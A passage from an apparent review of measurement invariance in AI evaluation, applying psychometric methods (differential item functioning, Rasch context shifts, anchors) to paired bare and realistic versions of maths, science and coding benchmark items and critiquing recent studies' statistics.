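3. **Same intercepts.** Respondents of equal ability have the same expected score in both conditions.

Suppose models' abilities run from −2 to 2 and their expected score on bare items, in percent, is 70 + 10 × ability. If the expected score in context is 60 + 10 × ability, only the intercept has changed, and every model scores 10 points lower. If it is 60 + 4 × ability, the loading has changed too. The strongest model falls from 90% to 68% while the weakest rises from 50% to 52%, so no single number describes the context effect.

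Comparing the averages of two groups of students requires equal intercepts. Unequal intercepts are acceptable in a study of isomorphic pairs, because a general drop in scores on the realistic versions is one of the things the study is meant to measure. Differences in structure or loadings are a greater concern. In the Rasch model, all loadings are assumed to be equal, and an item's difficulty corresponds to its intercept.

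### Matching respondents by ability

Invariance can also fail in a single item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if its difficulty differs between groups of respondents matched by ability. Researchers often match them by rest score, the number of other items on the test that a respondent got right.

Suppose 150 students and 150 chatbot sessions take a chemistry test, and one question includes a diagram. The results on that question are:

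| Rest score | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 120 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| High | 24 of 30 (80%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| All | 84 of 150 (56%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

The chatbots do better overall, but worse than students with similar rest scores. They lead only because a larger share of them are in the high band. The odds of a correct answer are 1 for students and 0.5 for chatbots in the low band, and 4 and 2 in the high band, so the students' odds are twice as high in both.

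The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. For each band, it multiplies the students who were right by the chatbots that were wrong, and divides by the number of respondents in the band. It adds up the results, does the same for students who were wrong and chatbots that were right, and divides the first sum by the second:

(60 × 20/150 + 24 × 40/150) ÷ (60 × 10/150 + 6 × 80/150) = 14.4 ÷ 7.2 = 2

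Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used this method on real data. They followed a rule from educational testing that calls an odds ratio of 1.5 moderate and a ratio of 2 large. They also used logistic regression, which needs no bands:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × rest score + b₂ × group + b₃ × rest score × group

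The term b₂ represents one group having the same advantage at every ability level. The term b₃ represents how that advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises, so it can detect unequal loadings.

The researchers ran six chatbots, three older and three newer, 20 times each on two tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the exam questions. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged 10 on each test.

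To see how many of these flags might be false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times and repeated both analyses. Regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam but repeatedly flagged three on the chemistry test, all of which poorly separated strong students from weak ones. The Mantel-Haenszel method produced scattered false alarms on both tests, so the researchers recommend using regression, and only on questions that separate students reasonably well.

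Both methods flagged the same 20 questions, but the two published lists disagree on every one about whether it was harder for students or for chatbots. This suggests that one list has its labels swapped, though the paper describes it as considerable disagreement between the methods. The regression list fits the raw scores better. For example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots correctly answered one question that it lists as harder for chatbots.

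Two chemistry experts then looked for explanations. Chatbots did relatively well on questions with tempting misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms, and badly on questions with diagrams or long calculations. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained it, and they did not examine the unflagged questions, so their explanations are still hypotheses. Pairs would be a good way to test them, for example the same question with a diagram and with a written description.

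The check with random samples also doesn't account for repeated sessions from the same model. Each sample consisted of different people, while the 120 chatbot sessions came from only six models. If one model always misreads a diagram, the same error appears in up to 20 sessions, and the analysis counts those sessions as separate evidence.

### From paper to computer

Matching by ability is necessary because the two groups contain different respondents. In a study of item pairs, the same model takes both versions, so each model is matched with itself. The best precedents for this design come from school tests that moved from paper to computer.

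PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, moved from paper to computer in 2015. OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes a trial in which schools randomly assigned students to older questions on paper, the same questions on a computer, or new questions. The older questions' difficulties on paper correlated at 0.94 with their difficulties on a computer.

In 2017, the organisers of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, gave each student a paper test and a computer test, with half the students starting on paper. Fishbein, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *The TIMSS 2019 Item Equivalence Study*, report results for 16,894 fourth graders and 9,164 eighth graders. They first removed questions that clearly didn't work on screen, such as those that required students to draw or to enter fractions they couldn't type. On the remaining questions, students still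 scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on the computer in mathematics and 1.6 points lower in science.

| Study | Respondents in the two conditions | Items in the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | Different students | Same |
| TIMSS | Same students | Different |
| AI pairs | Same models | Same tasks |

Neither school study could give a student the same question twice, because the student might remember it. Researchers can give the same tasks to the same AI models more than once by starting a fresh session each time.

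### A Rasch model with a context term

To apply the Rasch model to pairs, one can add a term for context, which is 0 for the bare version and 1 for the contextual one:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty − shift × context

The shift is the loss in log-odds that comes with the setting. There are three main possibilities:

| Pattern | What the shift depends on | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
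| Uniform shift | Nothing, so it is one number | Every model loses the same amount on every item. |
| Item-specific shifts | The item | The average loss depends on which items the test includes. |
| Separate ability in context | The model, and perhaps also the item | The ranking in context may differ from the ranking on bare items. |

If the story changes only the difficulty of each item, comparing models on the same items is still fair, because each change affects all the models equally, but not if one model gets mostly stories about vans and another mostly stories about hospitals. If the story versions require a separate ability, each model needs two scores, even when all the models take the same items.

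The OECD fitted versions of all three patterns to the PISA data, using a model that also lets loadings differ between items. In mathematics, allowing item-specific shifts lowered AIC, a measure of misfit with a penalty for complexity, by 7,039 points. Adding a separate ability for computer tests lowered it by only another 713. The model with the separate ability fitted best in every subject, but its estimates of students' scores correlated at 0.999 with those from the model with only item-specific shifts. The OECD therefore chose the model with only item-specific shifts and concluded that both modes measured the same construct.

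That was reasonable for scoring students, but the trial was not a strong test of whether the computer version measured a separate ability. No student took both versions, so researchers could not check directly whether students who did well on paper also did well on a computer. Fishbein and colleagues had students take both, and found adjusted correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 between their paper and computer scores. The test was harder on a computer, but the ranking of students was nearly the same.

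AI models in realistic settings may not behave like this. The next table shows three invented models' log-odds of answering items of difficulty 0 correctly, with the probabilities in brackets. In both contextual columns, the models lose exactly 1 logit on average.

| Model | Bare | In context, uniform shift | In context, separate ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) | 0.2 (55%) |
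| B | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.7 (67%) |
| C | 1.0 (73%) | 0.0 (50%) | 0.6 (65%) |

Average accuracy falls by about 19 percentage points in both cases, so the average context effect alone can't distinguish them. Model A remains the best under a uniform shift, but if performance in context depends on a separate ability, A drops to last place and B is best.

To tell them apart, researchers should calculate each model's loss and test whether the losses differ by more than chance would explain. With 200 independent pairs and one attempt at each version, each loss in the table would have a standard error of about a quarter of a logit. A loses 1.8 logits and C loses 0.4, a difference much too large to be due to chance. With 20 pairs, the standard errors would be about three times as large, and the same difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

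### Anchors, and what a common shift means

If every model's log-odds fall by the same amount on every item in the realistic setting, the setting may have made the items harder or the models less able. For example, a model with ability 2 has log-odds of 1 on an item of difficulty 1. If its log-odds fall to 0 in the realistic setting, the difficulty may have risen to 2, or the ability may have fallen to 1. Both explanations predict the same answers, so more data can't distinguish between them.

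The two school studies resolved this in opposite ways. The OECD assumed that the randomly assigned groups were equally able, so it attributed the difference in scores to the questions. Fishbein and colleagues fixed the difficulty of each question at its value on paper, so the difference appeared as lower achievement on the computer. Mathematics scores were 14 points lower, which they equate with about a quarter of a year's progress in primary school or half a year's in middle school. This drop follows from the decision to hold difficulty fixed, since sitting at a computer doesn't change how much mathematics students know.

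The same decision affects how to interpret the PISA results. According to Schools Week, John Jerrim used data from the trial to show that students in Germany scored up to 26 points lower on a computer than on paper. The OECD reported very few significant differences between modes within countries, but it made that comparison after adjusting the difficulty of questions that were harder or easier on a computer. That adjustment had already removed much of any loss that countries shared.

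Researchers often use anchors, which are items they assume to be equally hard in both conditions. They treat any change on the anchors as a change in ability and measure the other items against it. Suppose models' log-odds of answering correctly fall by 1.0 on each of three items and by 1.8 on a fourth. If the first three items are the anchors, ability has fallen by 1.0 and the fourth item has become 0.8 logits harder. If the fourth item is the anchor, ability has fallen by 1.8 and the other three have become 0.8 logits easier. Researchers can tell from these data that the drop on the fourth item was 0.8 logits larger than on the others, but not which items changed in difficulty.

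Pair studies have no obvious anchors, meaning items known to be equally difficult in both versions, because every contextual item has a setting. Without anchors, researchers can't tell whether a drop in score means that the tasks became harder or the models less able. They can define ability as performance on the bare items and report the whole drop as a context effect, without claiming either explanation. A dispatcher who uses the model can expect the same number of wrong arrival times under both explanations. The choice also doesn't affect differences between two models' drops in score or between two items' shifts in difficulty.

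### Translated benchmarks

Translation is a useful comparison because it is also meant to change a task's surface but not its solution. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied two translated benchmarks. MGSM contains 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU contains 400 multiple-choice questions on many subjects in seven languages. They ran just over 100 AI models on each benchmark and fitted a separate Rasch model for each language.

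For anchors, they chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They then tested the other items for DIF against English:

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tested items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, or 38 points for the items with significant differential item functioning (DIF).

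These percentages exclude the anchor items. On MGSM, 187 of the 250 problems were tested, so 48.3% is about 90 problems, or 36% of the benchmark if none of the anchors shifted. The choice of anchors is also somewhat circular, because the same answers determined which items counted as stable and how far the others had shifted.

Difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, which the researchers interpret as a sign that such questions survive translation well. Puzzlingly, science, technology and mathematics questions also showed DIF most often, at 45%, and humanities questions least often, at 24%. Both results can hold because a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that individual questions keep their difficulty.

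Item-specific shifts in difficulty are clearly common in translation, though the exact percentages are uncertain. A rewrite into a realistic setting may cause them too, and a team that reports only the average context effect would miss them. But the study tested whether questions change in difficulty, not whether a model has a separate ability in each language, so it can't show how often a model that leads in English falls behind in Swahili.

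Some evidence suggests that changes in prompt format affect models differently. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, treats each prompt layout as a group. It analyses the answers of five models under 6,005 layouts, which differ in features such as the order of the answer options. Scores depended strongly on the layout, and some models were consistently more sensitive than others. A small set of tasks also had unusual shifts in difficulty, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. If models differ in how much they react to the order of options, they may well differ in how they react to a story, though the same models won't necessarily be the most affected.

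### Should AI evaluation borrow from psychology at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should develop new tests for AI models instead of giving them human ones. Their reason is that psychologists choose and calibrate test items using a particular human population, and a score may mean something different outside that population. They gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%.

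This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 sessions used one model and the same questions in the same order, so the variation among sessions was largely random. A hundred interviews with one person might not reproduce the loadings found across the 470 people either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to drop those items. They concede that treating one model as a population is disputable.

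They make a more general argument that doesn't depend on this experiment. They note that the original MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a model trained further on law can overtake another in the average score while being much worse at chemistry. Scores may therefore measure different things even when all the respondents are AI models.

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, take the opposite approach. They gave four models 88 mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011 and scored the answers using the difficulties and loadings that the test's organisers had estimated from students. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, scored significantly higher than students in South Korea, the best of 56 regions, when measured by percentage correct (p < 0.01). The difference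 was not significant with psychometric scoring (p = 0.24).

Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4V was not better than every human group, but a non-significant difference does not rule that out. Their scoring also assumes that a question is as hard for an AI model, relative to the other questions, as it is for a student. The comparison of chatbots and students in chemistry shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, and four models are too few to check it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that tests validated only on humans may not suit language models, but consider them better than unvalidated benchmarks.

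Researchers can use the methods without the human calibration. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes work with 172 language models and 22 benchmarks that used an adaptive test, which picks each item according to how the model did on earlier ones. The test estimated a model's score on a whole benchmark to within 2%, using between 1% and 18% of the benchmark's items. This is good evidence that psychometric models can summarise AI results, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure what their names suggest, or that a score carries over to another setting.

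Sühr and colleagues object to applying human tests and human traits to AI, but they recommend testing invariance with standard psychometric methods, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They also point out that AI research has the advantage of being able to change an item and observe the effect on the same model. Researchers do this with isomorphic pairs, which require no item difficulties or norms from human test-takers. The objection is strong against the claim that a model has the mathematical ability of a good eighth grader, but much weaker against the claim that model A's score drops more in context than model B's.

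### Too few models, and too much alike

Even with AI-specific tests, there may be too few AI models to tell whether both versions measure the same ability. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that developers can track a single custom model on a benchmark, but that psychometric modelling needs many respondents. Suppose ten models' bare and contextual scores correlate at 0.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the two abilities may be almost identical or quite different. With 100 independent models, the interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.93.

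A small sample of models is a serious problem for someone who wants to describe AI models in general, and testing with many items can't make up for it. It matters less to a firm choosing among three models, because the firm isn't trying to generalise beyond those three. It can give each model hundreds of pairs and compare their losses directly.

Models built from the same base model provide less information than the same number of independent models, because their results are correlated. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which developers built from a few common base models. If 100 models come from ten families of ten, and results within a family correlate at 0.5, the formula for pairs from the same template shows that they carry about as much information as 18 independent models. Dhar and colleagues calculated their standard errors as if each model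 were independent, so some of their significant shifts may be due to a few large families. Resampling whole families would give confidence intervals that account for this correlation.

There is also no agreed population of AI models from which to draw a random sample, so correlations in particular depend on which models a study includes. If it includes many very weak models and many very strong ones, bare and contextual scores will correlate highly, even if the ranking among the strong models changes completely between versions. A buyer cares only about the strong models. Researchers should name the models that their result covers and report the correlation separately for the range of ability that matters.

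When models' scores fall in a narrow range, chance errors can hide real agreement between the two versions. If half the variation in each set of scores is due to chance, the scores will correlate at only 0.5 even when the underlying abilities are identical. This is likely when all the models score near the top of the scale and a few errors decide their order. Researchers could easily mistake the low correlation for evidence that the contextual items measure a separate ability. Running the bare items twice shows how well scores agree when the setting does not change. Harder items or repeated attempts can then raise that agreement before researchers compare it with the agreement between bare and contextual scores.

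## Results from mathematics and science problems

Much of the evidence about context effects in AI models comes from mathematics, where a writer can change a problem's story and keep a single checkable answer. ContextMATH, which Cao and colleagues published in January 2026, comes closest to a large set of isomorphic pairs. It covers 61 models from 2024 and 2025, and there seems to be no published run on models from late 2026.

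### Competition problems rewritten as stories

Cao and colleagues created a story version of every problem from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems per year, and of the harder problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For each AIME problem, they also created a second story in which the solver has to work out some of the conditions. OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the stories, and three people with advanced computer science degrees and a background in competition mathematics reviewed them.

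GPT-5, released in August 2025, did best on the stories:

| GPT-5 | Original | Story | Story with conditions to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

Each figure comes from one attempt at 30 problems. Over the two years, GPT-5 solved 54 of the 60 originals, 49 of the plain stories and 44 of the harder stories. Even if GPT-5 solved five problems only in their original version and none only as plain stories, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The net drop of ten on the harder stories is more difficult to explain by chance.

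The fall across models is more convincing. All 15 proprietary models did worse on the plain stories than on the originals for AIME 2025, and 14 of the 15 did for AIME 2024. The 46 open models, which attempted each problem 16 times, generally did worse too. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 81% to 68% on AIME 2024 and from 92% to 83% on MATH-500. But scores can vary a good deal with the particular story. GPT-4.1 mini solved 27% of the first set of AIME 2024 stories but averaged 38% on two other sets written for the same problems.

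In their summary, Cao and colleagues report that proprietary models lost 13 points on the plain stories and 20 on the harder ones, while open models lost 13 and 34 points respectively. These are percentage points, although the introduction gives them as percentages. For proprietary models, the relative drops would be 23% and 37%.

The accuracies published for each open model give a drop of about 22 points on the harder stories, not 34. Comparing the harder stories with an average of the originals that includes MATH-500 gives 34, which is probably where the figure came from. But MATH-500 is much easier and has no harder stories. With it left out, open models lost about as many points as proprietary ones.

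If memorisation of the originals explained the drop, the drop should be larger for the 2024 problems, which had been public for longer. For the proprietary models, it was slightly smaller, at 12 points compared with 14. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although settling the question would require testing the models on the same problems with new numbers.

Only the plain stories are close to isomorphic to the originals, because the harder ones add steps. The prompt for the harder stories also called for irrelevant details, such as a drone's battery capacity, so GPT-5's 66.7% does not measure a context effect.

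Even the plain stories change more than the setting, because the prompt banned symbols and mathematical terms such as "triangle", and those terms often point to a method. The review may also have favoured Gemini and GPT-5, because the reviewers tried each story on them and looked for ambiguity if those models failed. Stories that only other models failed did not get this check, so the drop for GPT-5 may be too small compared with the drops for its competitors.

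### Errors in setting up the problem

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors that DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on story versions of problems they had solved in their original form. About 80% of the failures involved setting up the wrong mathematical problem, and far fewer involved calculation or logic. Whether a setup error counts against a model's mathematical ability depends on what the test is meant to measure.

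Unclear wording in the story may have caused some of these errors. In one published example, two rectangular platforms stand beside a straight track, one 107 metres long and 16 wide, the other 184 metres long and 17 wide. The positions of the corners imply that the first platform's length runs from front to back. To match the original problem, the second platform's length has to run from left to right, but the story omits this. DeepSeek R1 interpreted "long" as front to back for both platforms, which is a reasonable reading, but GPT-5 classified it as a misinterpretation.

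Another example gives the limit on a gear's rotation time as "six rotations per minute", which is a speed, not a time. The solver is supposed to conclude that a rotation takes at least ten seconds. DeepSeek R1 did not, again at least partly because of the wording.

In a separate test, models had to reduce a story to its bare mathematical problem, and o1-mini judged whether the result matched the original problem. GPT-5 succeeded on 81.4% of stories overall and 85.6% of those it could solve. Cao and colleagues conclude that a correct set-up is a prerequisite for a correct answer, but the link is weak for GPT-5, since the two percentages would be about equal if set-up and answer were unrelated. The link is stronger for smaller models such as Qwen3-4B, which succeeded on 61.6% of stories overall and 79.2% of those it solved.

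Training on stories improved performance, but not only on stories. Cao and colleagues trained untuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 ordinary problems, on story versions of the same problems, or on both. The 14-billion-parameter model then scored as follows on AIME 2024:

| Training data | Original | Story | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 11.0% | 3.8 points |
| Ordinary problems | 50.4% | 39.0% | 11.4 points |
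| Stories | 58.3% | 46.4% | 11.9 points |
| Both | 56.5% | 52.5% | 4.0 points |

Training on stories alone raised both scores but left the gap as wide as training on ordinary problems did. Training on the mixture narrowed the gap to 4 points, but the gap on AIME 2025 was still nearly 13 points. The gap was small before training mostly because the model could solve so few problems at all.

Splitting the work between two copies of Qwen3-14B did not help either. The model solved 57.7% of the stories directly and 56.2% when another copy first turned each story into a bare problem. Training that copy specifically to recover the original problems lowered the result to 24.6%.

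### New names and new settings

ContextMATH changes the notation and the setting together. In PutnamGAP, Hao and colleagues test the two changes separately, using 1,051 university competition problems from 1938 to 2024. They renamed the symbols in four ways and wrote one version that changed the mathematical setting but kept the proof plan. They then ran 18 models, the strongest from 2025. The average drops below are calculated from their results for each model.

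| Change | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | V becomes "volume" | 0.8 points |
| Unrelated nouns | V becomes "calendar" | 2.7 points |
| Misleading names | V becomes "surfacearea" | 2.9 points |
| Random strings | V becomes "mnbvcxza" | 3.2 points |
| Changed setting | A solid made of two cones becomes one cone | 10.0 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18 models, solved 78.4% of the original problems, 72.9% of those with random strings and 63.5% of those with a changed setting. The small drops in the first four rows are good evidence that notation matters a little. The drop in the last row is harder to interpret because changing the setting can make a problem more difficult.

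Hao and colleagues checked this by asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare the difficulty of each original with its changed version, without seeing any model's results. It judged 537 pairs equally hard, 487 harder after the change and 27 easier. On the 537 equal pairs, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the worst kind of renaming. Based on the overall average, accuracy on the other pairs fell by about 17 points. Most of the 10-point drop therefore seems to come from changes that made the problems harder, although the equal pairs had harder originals than the other pairs, so accuracy on them started lower and had less room to fall.

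Hao and colleagues prefer another statistic, the share of originally solved problems that a model fails after the change. For renaming, this share was 34% across all models, though their average accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, from 28.3% to 25.9%. Gains on problems the models had first failed must have offset about three quarters of the losses. This is a real example of the selection trap described in the section on running the pairs.

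DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, did no better. On a sample of 100 problems, it lost 12 points with random strings and 24 points with changed settings. The second comparison uses only 76 pairs because many attempts produced no valid solution, and it does not separate out the harder problems.

To investigate why models fail, Hao and colleagues also compared each model's solution to a renamed problem with its correct solution to the original, after translating the names back. Failed solutions shared fewer words with the earlier solution than successful ones did, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference was only 0.23 when they used an expert's solution for comparison. They conclude that models drift away from their own earlier reasoning after a renaming.

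But a wrong solution usually differs from a right one, whatever caused the mistake. Rerunning the original problem and examining the failures would show how much of the difference comes from the new names.

Their other test is more informative. They gave four models the changed problems that the models had failed after solving the originals, either alone or with the opening of an expert's solution as a hint. The reruns without a hint show how many of the failures were due to chance. On the renamed problems, the expert's hint clearly helped, as the models solved 90 cases only with it and 28 only without it. Giving a model the opening of its own earlier solution did not help significantly.

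The expert's opening made no significant difference on problems with changed settings. Hao and colleagues infer that models fail these problems for a different reason. They may be right, but this test could more easily have missed a real benefit because it covers one type of change, while the other test pools four.

### School problems

Recent models lose little accuracy on easier problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, the set of school problems with altered names and numbers. The model's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when it reasoned in words.

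*Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison closer to an isomorphic pair. It presented 85 algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations in words, the same three forms that Koedinger and Nathan used with students. The five models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to answer without showing their working, their average accuracy differed only modestly across the three forms, though some models were more sensitive to the form than others. Having the models write code instead did not consistently narrow the differences.

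In one published example, the word problem and its equation do not quite match. George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the solver has to find how far he went if the trip took six hours. The equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, gives the one-way distance, 15.7 miles, but a reader could just as well answer 31.3 miles for the whole trip.

Strohmaier and colleagues changed only the context of 20 problems from the PISA test, in case models had memorised the published versions. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, solved all 20 originals and all 20 new versions in each of five attempts. Students solved 41% of the originals on average. The problems are too easy to reveal a small context effect in o3, and a perfect score on 20 problems is compatible with failing up to about 14% of similar ones.

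Some changes of tone lower scores more than others. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in emotional language, and eight models scored between 2 and 3 percentage points lower on the rewrites that sounded reasonably natural. Unusual prose alone does not explain this drop, because a bureaucratic style caused none in two small models from 2024, even though that version sounded the least natural.

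Stating a problem in words can also raise scores. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) gave models and people a task about personal relationships, in plain English and in abstract notation. Models averaged 95% in English and 80% in the notation, while people averaged 85% and 74%. A realistic setting may therefore raise a model's score if the bare version uses unfamiliar notation. AIME problems use standard notation that models have seen many times, which may be one reason why putting them in stories made them harder.

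### Problems that need common sense

Strohmaier and colleagues also studied problems in which the setting affects the solution. They reviewed 213 studies of language models and word problems, published through 2024, and found that 146 used GSM8K, where most problems need only arithmetic on the given numbers. Only three studies used classic tasks from research on mathematics education.

They then gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and marked the answers by hand. On the 213 standard problems, the models scored between 86% and 100%, with o3 scoring 100%. On 39 classic problems that call for common sense, including the one about planks that cannot be glued back together, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5.

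Problems with no sensible answer were the hardest. In the best-known one, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. In the original study, 78% of first and second graders combined the numbers anyway. The AI models usually noticed the flaw in this problem but did worse when the flaw was less obvious. Across all problems of this type, o3 calculated an answer without mentioning a flaw 29% of the time.

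Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems" and have mastered a superficial procedure. The scores support the weaker claim that models from 2025 sometimes ignored an impossible situation when the numbers seemed to fit a calculation. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they described the task only as solving a mathematical word problem. A model that usually takes the planks into account is using some knowledge of planks. Strohmaier and colleagues themselves expect that prompting models to check for realism would improve the results.

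### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, use pairs for another purpose. They want to know whether a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, improves its reasoning or helps it recall facts. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of science problems. Two problems form a pair if they meet four conditions:

1. They come from different sciences (physics, chemistry, biology or earth science).
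2. They have the same type of solution, such as recalling a formula and substituting numbers.
3. Replacing each fact needed for one problem with a corresponding fact turns its solution into the solution of the other.
4. They have no required facts in common.

The last condition makes these pairs quite different from isomorphic pairs as defined here, which require the same knowledge. The reasoning can also match only loosely. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas from PV = nRT in the first problem and the pH of a weak acid from −log √(KₐC) in the second. Both involve recalling a formula and substituting numbers, but only the second needs a square root and a logarithm.

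Abdaljalil and colleagues compared five reasoning models or modes with standard ones, all released in 2024 or 2025. They counted a gain when the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version failed. They argue that if reasoning mode improved the reasoning itself, it should help on both problems in a pair. They found gains on 69 pairs, and in 63 of these (91.3%) the gain was on only one problem. They infer that the gains depend on knowledge.

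Gains are rare, so the inference depends on how many pairs would show gains on both problems by chance. In the comparison between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning produced gains on 15 of the 144 first problems and 7 of the 144 second problems. If these gains were independent, the expected number of pairs with gains on both problems would be 144 × (15/144) × (7/144) = 0.73. The table gives the same calculation for all five comparisons.

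| Reasoning version / standard version | Gain on one member | Gain on both | Both expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / GPT-4o mini | 16 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on / off | 17 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on / off | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Total | 63 | 6 | 1.92 |

If gains on the two members of a pair were unrelated, about 97% of pairs would fall in the first column, but only 91.3% did. Both members gained in six pairs, about three times as many as expected by chance. If anything, gains on the two members tend to occur together, the opposite of what Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude.

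Six pairs are too few to prove that shared reasoning is the cause, especially as four of them come from a single comparison. Similar difficulty within each pair may also explain the result. A better test would compare each problem's real partner with random problems of the same difficulty from the same science as the partner, and check whether the partner gains more often.

Many of the gains may also be noise. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Each model's total changed by only one problem, so there is little improvement to attribute to either knowledge or reasoning.

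Abdaljalil and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by calling their percentage an upper bound, because better reasoning might help only on the harder problem in a pair. They also randomly swap which problem counts as first, but as they point out, this cannot change the share of gains that occur on only one problem in a pair. They do not compare that share with the share expected if gains on the two problems were unrelated.

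About 23% of all requests, including those for three other benchmarks, produced no usable answer, mostly because the model reached its output limit. For Qwen3-32B, this affected 88 of the 288 problems with reasoning on and 86 with it off. Using only valid responses, Abdaljalil and colleagues find that 34 of the 36 gains in the three main comparisons occur on only one member of a pair. The percentage is therefore stable when missing responses are excluded, but it still has to be compared with the same baseline, so this check does not make the conclusion better supported.

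Faulty answer keys could push the percentage up. In one published pair, the solver calculates the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range, first for oxygen intake and then for a salt solution. The key gives 0.6247 for both, which is right for the first problem, but the correct answer to the second is 0.878. A model that solves both correctly gets credit for only one, so this pair can hardly ever show a gain on both problems. The two problems also require the same statistical knowledge, which violates the fourth condition.

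A simpler way to make a pair is to keep the problem and remove some of the facts given in it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses 169 textbook problems that originally supplied formulas or constants. The rewritten versions omit these but have the same answers, and a reference model could still solve every one. Four models, all without reasoning mode, answered both versions. The strongest model's score fell by 1.8 percentage points and the others' by 5.5, 9.3 and 18.5, with larger drops for smaller models. The missing formulas or constants are the only intended difference between the versions, so the drop is much easier to interpret than a gain on one of two unrelated science problems.

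## Results from coding and medical tasks

To make a coding or medical task more realistic, researchers usually leave out facts, much as the environmental science study left out formulas. Real users seldom write full specifications, and patients do not arrive with a list of their clinical findings. A model that does worse on the realistic version may be bad at handling realistic requests, or it may lack information it needs.

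### Short requests for software changes

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are widely used coding benchmarks. In each task, an agent (an AI model that can run commands and edit files) receives a code repository and a description of a problem, usually from a real bug report. The agent changes the code, and a program then runs tests the agent has never seen. *RealSWE* keeps the repository and tests and changes only the description.

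Pairs that share a repository and require the same edits hold the largest sources of difficulty constant. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied one model's attempts at 45,769 tasks. Its success depended mostly on how scattered the required edits were and how large the repository was. The wording of the description mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. The model always solved about half of the tasks and never solved another third, so rewording the description can probably change the result on only a minority of them.

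RealSWE analysed 718 real opening messages from developers to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. Most of the developers also wrote casually, while nearly all the benchmark descriptions were formal.

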